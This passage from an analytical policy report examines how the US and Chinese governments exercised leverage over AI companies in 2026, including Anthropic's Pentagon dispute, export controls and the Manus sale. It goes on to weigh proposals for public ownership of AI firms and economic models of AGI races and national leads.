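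On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not acted by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. Morse points out that since 2018 the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases.

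### What the Pentagon gained and lost

The Pentagon tried to direct Anthropic and ended up blocking it from military work. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did, so no court decided whether the government could force a laboratory to supply a model on terms the laboratory had rejected. Anthropic's refusal was a lawful choice. The government could punish the company for refusing, within limits the courts are still working out, but it did not get Claude without the two restrictions.

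The Pentagon did find other suppliers after its break with Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal within hours, and in April Google accepted terms allowing "any lawful government purpose". Any laboratory that now negotiates with the Pentagon knows what happened to Anthropic, and that could matter more to officials than a single contract.

The government lost access to a model that Hegseth himself had praised, but it soon wanted Anthropic's technology again. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new Mythos model to find and fix security flaws in important software. Amodei met senior White House officials ten days later. Around that time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cites.

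Anthropic could afford to refuse because the Pentagon was a minor customer. Its contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, so each year's share was at most about 2 percent of what Anthropic earned in 2025. The danger was losing business from everyone else who worked with the military. Anthropic told the courts that the designation put hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in business at risk. Lin's rulings removed much of that danger, and in November investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

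### The June export directive

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models at the time. Anthropic disabled both for every customer, including Americans. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic accepted conditions, and the models returned the next day.

A ban on foreigners also cut off Americans because Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign. A laboratory may know a customer's credit card and internet address, but neither reveals citizenship. The ban applied to foreigners wherever they were, including an Indian engineer in Ohio who looks much the same to Anthropic as her American colleague. Identifying users is harder still when a software company builds Claude into its product, because Anthropic sees requests from that company and usually knows nothing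 about the person who typed them.

Checking passports for millions of users would have taken far longer than a day, and resellers would have had to do it too. A mistake would also have been dangerous, since willful violations of American export law carry up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic could have kept serving a short list of verified Americans, but shutting down general access was the only safe way to comply immediately.

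The directive also went further than the normal rules on releasing technology to foreigners, which probably do not cover someone who only asks a chatbot questions. Anthropic might have had a decent legal argument that the department had overreached. But a lawsuit could have taken months, while accepting the conditions brought the models back in 19 days.

The shutdown put much more financial pressure on Anthropic than the Pentagon had, because a few weeks without its best products threatened far more business than losing the Pentagon contract did. At its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, the company would take in about $3.5 billion in 19 days. The shutdown must have cost less than that, because Anthropic kept selling its other models and its revenue had not yet reached that level.

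Commerce had used a power to block, but its conditions came closer to directing the company. A government that can take a company's main product off the market can offer to allow it back in exchange for a promise. This works only while the company wants to sell, so officials would have much less leverage over a laboratory that kept an AGI for its own research, unless they also threatened the older models that brought in its revenue.

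The administration argued that foreign access to such capable models could endanger the United States. Mythos can find flaws in software, which helps an attacker as much as a defender. Foreign customers with access to a model can also distil it, so a ban might slow rivals. Anthropic itself had kept Mythos from the general public, which suggests it took some of these dangers seriously.

A ban by nationality is still a crude answer. It shut out a British security team trying to protect a hospital, but would have allowed access to an American criminal if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality. Because Anthropic could not, neither of them could use the models, and neither could American hospitals or the American engineers repairing flaws. For 19 days, the United States gave up much of its own use of two leading models to deny them to foreigners. The ban also gave foreign governments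 a reason to doubt American suppliers.

The Center for American Progress is right to complain that the directive was unprecedented, but that does not show it was unlawful. Congress wrote export law broadly, and because Anthropic complied, no court had to decide how far that law reaches.

### Executive Order 14409 and the release of GPT-5.6

That month the administration also took a gentler approach in Trump's Executive Order 14409, which called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly says that it creates no licensing requirement. Participating companies would let officials examine a model while there was still time to patch vulnerable systems or ask for changes.

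That is a real improvement for a country trying to benefit from a private AGI, but the 30 days are counted back from the release date. A laboratory that built an AGI in January and used it only internally until August could follow the framework and still not tell the government until July, when a seven-month lead would be nearly over.

The government has not published the framework. In early November it was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy makes sense, since an attacker could learn from a list of the tests which abilities worry the government most. It is harder to see why the government should keep basic procedural details secret, such as who decides, how long a review may last and what a company can do if it disagrees.

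The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave an early indication of how voluntary cooperation might work. At the government's request, OpenAI at first released the model only to a limited group. The restriction gave officials some time before the wider release and cost OpenAI some early sales, but it did not last long. By August the cheap version, GPT-5.6 Luna, was among the most heavily used models on OpenRouter.

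OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but a company that had seen the government take two of Anthropic's models off the market would have good reason to doubt that it could refuse safely. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) makes the critics' case that the government now has a licensing system in practice. Officials can delay a model without publishing a standard, whereas under an ordinary licensing law Congress would set the standards and a company that failed them could appeal. If a company gives in to an informal request, there is no decision for a court to review.

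Supporters can answer that AI models have advanced faster than Congress has acted, and that a law that took two years to pass might come several generations of models too late. That is a good reason for temporary measures but a weaker one for leaving them unpublished, because the administration could have put the rules in writing without waiting for Congress.

Informal oversight also puts the government at a disadvantage, because companies can stop cooperating when it no longer suits them. An administration that has relied on their goodwill then has few other options. The Pentagon could not get the terms it wanted from Anthropic even though the two had a signed contract.

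### China and the sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and booking travel. Its founders started the company in China and moved the headquarters to Singapore in 2025. At the end of that year Meta announced that it would buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China.

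On 27 April, after the review, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, banned the foreign purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal.

Beijing blocked the sale of Manus but did not direct the company to build anything. Its power over Manus is still striking, because the company had its headquarters in Singapore and an American buyer. The founders remained within Beijing's reach after the company moved its legal seat, and Beijing still regarded the technology as Chinese. By contrast, Britain's current law on foreign takeovers would not let ministers stop British researchers from leaving the country.

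The order showed China's power, but what China gained from it is less obvious. Manus built its agent on other companies' models, including Claude, so the order did not keep a frontier model in China. It probably served mainly to warn other founders who hoped to leave through Singapore. But some of them may respond by leaving earlier, before they have a product that officials want to keep. Foreign investors may also pay less for Chinese start-ups that they might not be able to sell.

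The founders had little choice but to comply, since no Chinese court was likely to overrule the government as Lin had done in San Francisco. Meta is outside Beijing's direct reach, but it could hardly run Manus properly if the founders were stuck in China.

### From present models to AGI

Every system involved in these disputes had close substitutes. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and Google. If one laboratory had an AGI and its nearest rival was seven months behind, the government would lose much more by going without it. The laboratory could ask for better terms, but officials would also be more tempted to use force. So although the Pentagon case is good evidence that a company can refuse its government when the government has alternatives, it is a poor guide to what would happen if there were none.

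The evidence on speed applies better. Commerce took two models off the market immediately, and Lin suspended a designation 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit took six and a half months to rule on the other designation, nearly the length of the lead in the January-to-August example, and its decision may not be final. During a short lead, what a court allowed while considering the case could matter more than who eventually won.

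These cases are also an unusual sample. They became public because somebody refused or because the government acted too visibly to hide it. A laboratory that gave officials everything they asked for would leave no court record, so the rate of cooperation is probably higher than the disputes suggest. Three of the four cases also arose under one American administration, two of them with the same company. A different president might not have started the dispute, and a company with different founders might have signed on 27 February.

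One case showed that the US government can cut off worldwide access to a leading model within a day, and another showed that the Chinese government can stop the sale of a company that has moved abroad. But no state made a company hand over model weights, retrain a model or build a new one in any of the four cases. Hegseth came closest, but he did not carry out his threat.

Different parts of the government also wanted different things. In spring 2026 the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products as a security risk while the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos. Two months later the Commerce Department treated Anthropic's models as too valuable to share with foreigners. If a laboratory announced an AGI, its executives might receive several conflicting demands from the same government, and could use the disagreement to delay.

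## Proposals for giving the public a share of the profits

The disputes of 2026 were about who could use AI models and on what terms, and did not change who received the profits. The American public already has a claim on those profits through taxes. In the spring and summer, OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders each suggested that the public should also own shares in AI companies.

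### What the Treasury already collects

The federal government takes 21 percent of a company's taxable profit. It also taxes pay, including pay in shares, at up to 37 percent, and American investors' gains from selling shares at up to 23.8 percent.

While a laboratory is losing money, most of the tax it generates comes from its staff. An engineer who receives $1 million in shares could owe about $370,000 that year even if the company owes nothing. The company can deduct the $1 million from its taxable profit, which eventually saves it $210,000, so the Treasury gains about $160,000 overall.

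Corporate tax can arrive years after the first profits, because a company can use past losses to offset up to 80 percent of a later year's taxable profit. Suppose a laboratory has built up $100 billion in losses and then earns $50 billion a year. The last column shows what an owner of 5 percent of the shares could claim.

| Year of profit | Profit before tax | Old losses deducted | Tax at 21% | 5% of profit after tax |
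|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50 billion | $40 billion | $2.1 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Second | $50 billion | $40 billion | $2.1 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Third | $50 billion | $20 billion | $6.3 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Fourth and later | $50 billion | $0 | $10.5 billion | $2.0 billion |

For two years the 5 percent stake is worth slightly more than the tax. After that the tax is much larger, and the public would need to own almost 27 percent of the company to match it. A laboratory that kept expanding might take longer to reach that point, because since 2025 American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of domestic research and new equipment, including chips, in the year they spend the money.

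Where a laboratory holds its intellectual property also affects its tax bill. If it sells the foreign rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, customers in Germany can pay the subsidiary, which records the profit there. Google moved about $23 billion to Bermuda through a Dutch company in 2017 under such an arrangement, which it later ended. The United States now taxes part of such foreign profit and offers companies a rate of about 14 percent on export profits if they keep the intellectual property at home. If a third of the laboratory's $50 billion qualified for that rate, its yearly tax bill would fall from $10.5 billion to $9.3 billion.

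Some gains on shares are not taxed in the United States. Foreign investors generally owe no US tax when they sell, and people who donate shares to charity usually avoid the tax on the gain. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away stock worth about $112 billion, though Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the pledge is not binding. If they sold that stock instead, the Treasury would collect nearly $27 billion.

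### OpenAI's 5 percent and Trump's interest in stakes

OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in a policy paper in April 2026. In July the Financial Times reported a more specific plan, under which leading American AI companies would each give up 5 percent of their shares. According to CTV News, the plan was modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The Next Web (2026) noted that OpenAI would donate its shares, so the government would not have to buy them.

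At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5 percent of the company is worth $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each US resident. If a fund held that stake and paid out 5 percent of its value each year, each resident would get about $6 a year.

Most of that money would come from Americans who already own OpenAI shares, because a donated stake dilutes every existing shareholder and, by the earlier estimate, foreigners have a claim on only about 21 percent of OpenAI's profit. The country as a whole would therefore gain about $9 billion of the $42.6 billion, or $26 per person. The rest would be a transfer between Americans, which may be worth making for fairness but adds little to a national victory.

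Altman discussed the idea with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join, Tom's Hardware reported. Formal action would probably need congressional approval, according to Сизов's *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report. OpenAI has not announced a transfer of shares since then.

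Trump had told reporters in June about concepts in which the public "essentially becomes a partner" in AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes these as voluntary stakes. The president's former AI adviser David Sacks opposed Sanders's plan for government ownership, but Trump said he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics.

Nobody has explained how Trump's version would work. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism existed for it. According to an article in Semafor, the stakes will probably never materialize, but the export controls on Anthropic could be used to press companies to agree. Rinehart, a skeptic quoted in the article, expects no "dividends in any normal sense for a very long time". Without dividends, a fund would have to sell shares to pay anyone.

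### Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan on June 18. Under the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent, in stock. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI business from the rest so that the tax applied only to AI.

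The fund could spend 5 percent of its average market value each year but could not sell any stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Sanders said the money would come from dividends, which looks very hard to achieve at first. Five percent of a $7 trillion fund is $350 billion, and because the fund would own only half of the shares, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion in total. Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is about $68 billion a year. The bill covers profitable companies as well as laboratories, but Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms do not make a profit.

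Unlike OpenAI, Sanders also wants the public to have control. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and could try to block decisions it thought harmful. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The founders' special voting share would hinder the commission at Anthropic, so it would need additional rights there.

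Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it. Sanders told NPR in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that Altman met him in June and was "not enthusiastic" about the plan.

### Anthropic's preference for taxes and its own fund

Anthropic has mostly argued for taxes instead of government shareholding. Amodei wrote in June that if AI permanently reduced the demand for human work, many people would probably need long-term income support. He suggested paying for it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Anthropic has also suggested a "digital dividend", payments to Americans funded by taxes on the AI industry, according to GMA Network. In July a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the Trump administration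 had not discussed a government stake, according to The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*.

In October, Anthropic pledged at least 5 percent of its shares to its Public Benefit Fund, according to Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*. At the price of its public offering, 5 percent is worth about $75 billion, considerably more than 5 percent of OpenAI was worth in March. That is $219 per US resident, but residents have no right to the money. Elon Musk urged Anthropic to give shares to the public and promised one share of SpaceX to every American child. Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin (2026), in *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*, reported that Anthropic did not answer when asked whether its fund would give shares directly to Americans. The National's *Anthropic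 commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reported that Anthropic has named the labor market as one possible focus for the fund.

Individual gifts may reach the public sooner. Bessent said on November 20 that one of Anthropic's founders planned a large donation to Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026). He did not name the donor or give the amount.

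A tax is more reliable than a gift because the company cannot change its mind. But a tax can be slow to raise money, since a laboratory can be worth over $1 trillion for years before it owes much corporate tax. Shares, by contrast, have value from the first day because investors are already paying for profits they expect later.

### What came with the Intel stake

The closest precedent is Intel, the American chipmaker. In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of the company, at $20.47 a share, in exchange for $8.9 billion in subsidies that it had promised but not yet paid. According to betterthanrandom's *Wind of change*, the swap needed no new law or money, and Intel later traded at around $120. At that price the government had a paper gain of about $43 billion, about what 5 percent of OpenAI was worth in March.

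The government's stake in Intel came with very little power. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat or special right to information and would vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government also got an option to buy another 5 percent of the company if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. The option gives Intel a financial reason to keep the factories but does not let officials run them.

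OpenAI and Anthropic are not waiting for billions in promised subsidies that the government could convert into shares, so the government would have to buy shares, accept them as a gift or get Congress to take them.

A 5 percent holding with ordinary votes would give the government little more control than its Intel stake does. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the board, so the government could not choose any directors. At Anthropic, a stake of that size would not have helped Hegseth get Claude on his terms. Such a stake also would not give officials early warning of a new model.

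In the steel industry, the government has obtained control without a share of the profits. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, Washington received a "golden share", which pays no dividend but lets the government veto plant closures and certain other business decisions. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant, reportedly after Lutnick threatened a veto. SiliconANGLE (2026) raised the possibility of a similar arrangement for AI companies but found no sign of whether officials wanted one.

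One golden share could matter more than 5 percent of the profit in determining who can act on an AGI, though the veto it carries would only let its holder block decisions.

### Bostrom's plan for worldwide ownership

All of these proposals treat the public as the American public. By contrast, Nick Bostrom suggests in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that one or more companies should develop AGI and that people, funds and governments everywhere should be able to buy their shares. Rival governments could invest too, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country.

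The host government would still regulate the company and could stop it from selling a dangerous product. But it would promise not to nationalize the company, force out foreign shareholders or impose special punitive taxes, a promise that would rule out anything like Sanders's bill. To make the promise credible, Bostrom suggests signing treaties and placing some data centers and intellectual property abroad. A group of countries could also hold cryptographic keys that the data centers needed to run, so that several governments acting together could shut them down if the host broke the promise.

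Bostrom expects wide ownership to protect the company, because influential people in many countries would lose money if a government seized it. Rival states would also have a little less reason to race, since they could profit from someone else's success.

Bostrom also argues that the plan is fairer than American nationalization, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He puts the Gini coefficient of an American project at about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. The coefficient for world stock ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and someone in Nigeria with no savings gets nothing directly under either arrangement. Bostrom replies that governments and charities could buy shares for poor people, and that many countries would tax part of the profits.

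Selling shares to people around the world could greatly reduce the share of AGI profits that goes to the winning country. Suppose an American laboratory earned $100 before tax and the Treasury took $21. If the laboratory's owners were the same as OpenAI's are now, Americans would have a claim on about $62 of the remaining $79, and the country would get about $83 in total. If people instead bought shares in proportion to the size of their countries' economies, Americans would own about 26 percent, and the country would get about $42. Most of the profit would then go abroad, but Americans who had sold their shares would have been paid for them, and would lose out only if AGI turned out to be more profitable than the sale price had implied.

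Governments can already buy their citizens a share of Anthropic's profits, since its shares now trade publicly. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns on average about 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies. A stake of that size in Anthropic would be worth around $4,000 per Norwegian at the offering price, far more than the $125 that OpenAI's proposal would give each American. Norway would have to pay for its shares, so the stake would not be a windfall. But a country does not need to be first to AGI, or even to have a laboratory, to get a share of the profit.

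The weakest part of Bostrom's plan is the promise that the US government would leave an AGI company alone. After Anthropic's experience in 2026, a foreign investor could reasonably doubt that promise, and a future Congress could repeal a law requiring the government to keep it. Bostrom concedes that countries such as China would probably continue their own projects, because owning shares would not protect them if Washington cut off access to the system.

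### Conflicts of interest, bailouts and delay

Axios pointed out in July that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether it limited the release of an OpenAI model. If officials delayed a dangerous model, their own fund could lose money.

Supporters of public stakes can answer that the government already has this conflict. Once a laboratory pays the full tax rate, the Treasury's claim on its profit is about five times as large as a 5 percent shareholder's. This is a good answer if the fund owns equal stakes in every American laboratory. It is weaker if only OpenAI contributes, because the government, which regulates both companies, would profit when OpenAI took customers from Anthropic. Equal stakes would still give officials a reason to protect American laboratories from foreign competitors and free open-weight models. Foreign customers might also doubt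 the neutrality of a supplier that the American state partly owned.

Critics also suspect that the companies want protection in exchange for a public stake. OpenAI's offer became public shortly after the government asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* describes the 5 percent offer as a hedge against the 50 percent Sanders proposed. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit.

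A bailout would be the most expensive form of protection. The Decoder warns that a government shareholder would have a direct incentive to rescue a failing AI company with taxpayers' money. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of government support in late 2025 and quickly withdrew it, and Altman said that the market should deal with the company's mistakes. Sanders's bill would bar the fund from rescuing AI companies, though Congress could still use other money. A small stake is also a weak reason for a large rescue, because a government that had received $42.6 billion in shares for nothing would be foolish to spend $100 billion saving them. It might do so anyway if hospitals and the military depended on the company, but that pressure would exist without the shares.

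The last objection is that public ownership would slow development. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects to giving the government both major control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail. Sanders intends the bill to make slowing AI possible, because he wants the public to be able to refuse projects that could cause widespread job losses. Whether slower development is a drawback depends on how dangerous one thinks faster development would be. But if a country were trying to keep a seven-month lead, a commission that took three months to approve a new model would use up almost half of it.

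The tax could also discourage investment before the commission had made any decisions. According to Newsday, the bill also applies to companies that cross the threshold later, so a start-up whose annual sales grew from $199 million to $201 million would owe half of its stock. Investors would anticipate this and pay less for shares in young AI companies, or urge them to sell to a larger company before reaching the threshold. Sanders's supporters could fix much of this by phasing the tax in. A passive 5 percent stake would discourage investment far less and would not let a commission delay a model.

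## Models and scenarios of a company's lead becoming a state's advantage

People who speak of winning usually expect the first country to pull so far ahead that its rivals cannot catch up. That is more than a tax or a public stake would provide, which is part of the profit from an AGI for Americans. Economists have begun to model when such a lead could arise, and writers on national security have described how a government might come to control the winning system.

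### RAND's model of two competing economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND, models a leading economy and a following one. The income gap between them is determined by differences in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, the hardware that runs it and their ordinary capital. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when the gaps reinforce each other so strongly that nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance.

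A better AI system can do more jobs, so more firms adopt it. Wider use gives developers experience that improves the system, and higher income pays for more chips and data centers. Meanwhile, the follower copies the technology, and adoption slows in the leading economy as new uses for AI run out.

If hardware is plentiful, two equations describe what happens once the head start is over. Call the technology gap x and the gap in use z, each measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two economies:

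yearly change in x = λ₁x + βz

yearly change in z = ρx + λ₂z

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which each gap would shrink (if negative) or grow (if positive) by itself. β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ how much better technology widens its use. The lead fades only if

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ.

Suppose the gaps in technology and use would each shrink by about 18 percent a year on their own, which makes both λs −0.2 and their product 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the AI is not improving itself. The growth is slow, however, and a leader twice as far along in both technology and use would need about seven years to be four times as far along.

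Scarce hardware slows the leader down, because firms cannot use more AI than their chips can run. But it can also protect the leader, which earns more than the follower and so can buy more of the new hardware.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The lead faded in only about a fifth of them, regardless of the head start. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires growing about 26 percentage points faster every year. A longer head start made that gap more likely. When capital adjusted quickly, the share of simulations that reached it rose from 46 percent with a 3-month head start to 62 percent with a 24-month one.

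These shares depend on the values Sytsma chose for λ₁, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from a range of −0.3 to 0.5, which means about 62 percent of the runs assumed that AI would speed up its own improvement. In these equations, the lead grows in every such run. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 assumed self-improvement, and the other 82 came from the roughly 1,500 runs that did not. The top of the range comes from a rough calculation in which only the leader automates AI research, software progress becomes four times as fast, and a quarter of the speed-up remains after rivals imitate the leader. Assumptions less favorable to the leader would produce far fewer lasting leads from the same equations.

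Self-improvement also largely determines whether the follower can respond effectively. In Sytsma's model, the follower could act once the leader was five times as rich, with measures to slow the leader's technical progress and investment in hardware. At medium strength, these measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 67.5 percent of the cases without self-improvement but in only 6.2 percent of those with it. The 67.5 percent figure may be optimistic if the United States is ahead, since China would have to keep advanced chips from the country that designs most of them.

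### When the company and the country are different actors

The leader in Sytsma's model is a whole economy, with no AI company that could raise prices, sell to the rival or refuse a government order. Sytsma acknowledges that the model assumes competitive markets and omits both trade in goods and services and the division of income within each economy. These simplifications are reasonable in a study of growth, but they leave out most of what separates a private win from a national one.

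In the model, wider use of AI raises the home economy's income and improves its technology at the same time. But a company that sells in ninety countries can improve its technology by learning from customers everywhere, while much of the benefit goes to the places where those customers live. The company could keep its technological lead even as its home country lost its lead in using AI.

Money can leak abroad as well. Let μ be the strength of the link from higher income to new hardware, and λ₃ the rate at which a hardware gap changes by itself. When hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, a lead that would otherwise fade grows if

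βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ).

Let β = 0.5, λ₁ = −0.15 and λ₃ = −0.2, all within Sytsma's ranges. If μ is 0.06, the left side is 0.030 and the right side is 0.021, so the lead grows. If a third of the money goes to foreign shareholders instead of into hardware at home, μ falls to 0.04, the left side falls to 0.020 and the right side rises to 0.024, so the lead fades. The numbers are illustrative, but near the threshold a moderate outflow is enough to make a permanent national lead temporary.

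The company also decides whether to release its system or keep it for its own research. Sytsma does not model a disagreement between a government and a company in which one wants wide use and the other wants secrecy.

A huge income gap would not necessarily let a government coerce others, and Sytsma distinguishes economic dominance from the ability to coerce. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from Perry World House and RAND, discusses whether AGI would change the nuclear balance, among other topics. If AGI did not change that balance, a follower with nuclear weapons could still deter a leader 100 times as rich.

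### Races between companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) starts from companies instead of countries. Each company divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe. With more competitors, each company puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

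The three economists also find a critical market size, which seems to mean a number of competing companies. Companies expect to gain from the arrival of AGI if the market is smaller than this and to lose if it is larger, but they race in either case. According to Dziuda, in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), companies that expect to lose still race because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they had taken part, so they may as well try to win.

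As a much simpler example, suppose the winner gets a prize worth 100, every company would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of causing one. Each of n equal companies can expect 90/n from the prize, minus 10 for the risk. Two companies would gain 35 each, nine would break even, and ten would lose 1 each. But a company that left a race of ten would lose 10 instead of 1, because the other nine would carry on. In the full model, the danger also grows with the number of companies, so the break-even number would be lower.

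If all ten companies were American, the United States would be certain to win, but the companies together would still expect to lose 10. American users would also gain something, and American citizens could lose far more, but the companies in this example consider neither. So every American company can have a good reason to join a race that is bad for the country, even when no foreign company can win.

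Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI, but below the critical size it also makes AGI safer. They therefore do not conclude that governments should simply restrict computing power. Mergers or a cautious public project could help in some markets. A company that credibly promised to slow down could lead its rivals to slow down too.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, its size has no effect on their decision to race. Well-designed legal liability could still deter unsafe releases, presumably because it makes the company that caused the harm pay more than its competitors.

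Other work is more hopeful about stopping. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said they would prefer to slow down if their rivals did too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask what it would take for two such companies to stop. In their model, a company continues as long as a little more progress would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the added chance of disaster. If another month would raise profits by 3 percent, the company continues at a 1 percent risk, but at a 4 percent risk it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

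In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both companies stop by the point where the risk overtakes the gain, provided each can see immediately that the other has stopped. They may race until disaster is certain if they find out too slowly, or if neither trusts the other to be rational. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to the United States and China. That would be a problem for proposals to have the government take over and classify AGI research, because a foreign rival would probably find it harder to tell whether a secret project had stopped.

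*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that companies would slow down more readily if they counted the harm to society as well as their own losses. A government should count that harm, at least for its own citizens. But it would also count the military value of being first, which could make it keep going longer than a company would.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

A private lead would become a national one if the government took control before anyone else caught up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the government would do so. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to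 a secure site.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, soon after AGI. He argues that it could make existing weapons obsolete within years, and that a lead of a few months might decide a war. He thinks no government would leave its development to a start-up, and compares doing so to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

Aschenbrenner thinks a private laboratory could not protect an AGI system, and that if China stole the model's weights, the American lead would disappear overnight, whoever had trained the model. He believes adequate security would require vetting and constant monitoring of staff, as well as physical protection that only the state can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all of the leading American laboratories already, but it also concludes that a secure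 national project "wouldn't be easy" to set up.

Another question is who gives the orders. Elected governments control armies through laws, courts and long-established customs, while a laboratory has a chief executive and a board. Aschenbrenner points out that the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested", and he would rather rely on institutions that have lasted for centuries.

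He thinks the government's relationship with the companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the government would not necessarily own them. He expects companies to develop civilian uses privately once the most dangerous period has passed. In that case the government would have control and shareholders would keep much of the profit.

Aschenbrenner cites the pandemic as evidence that such a change could happen quickly. In late February 2020, American officials were still playing down the virus. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 percent of the economy. But sending money and closing businesses are much easier than running a laboratory. His other precedent, the atomic bomb, suggests a slower response. Einstein's letter reached President Roosevelt in 1939, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941.

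By December 2026 the forecast looked partly right. The government was much more involved than in 2024. It had taken two models off the market, blacklisted a supplier and asked for early access to new systems. It had not merged any laboratories or moved their researchers, but Aschenbrenner's deadline was still up to two years away. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, so he has a financial interest in people expecting AGI soon, though that does not weaken his reasoning.

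### Why a takeover may be neither inevitable nor efficient

Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but the US government did not nationalize those industries. It buys general inputs like these from private companies and keeps the last few steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. If AGI is also a general input, the Pentagon could buy it and protect only its own military applications.

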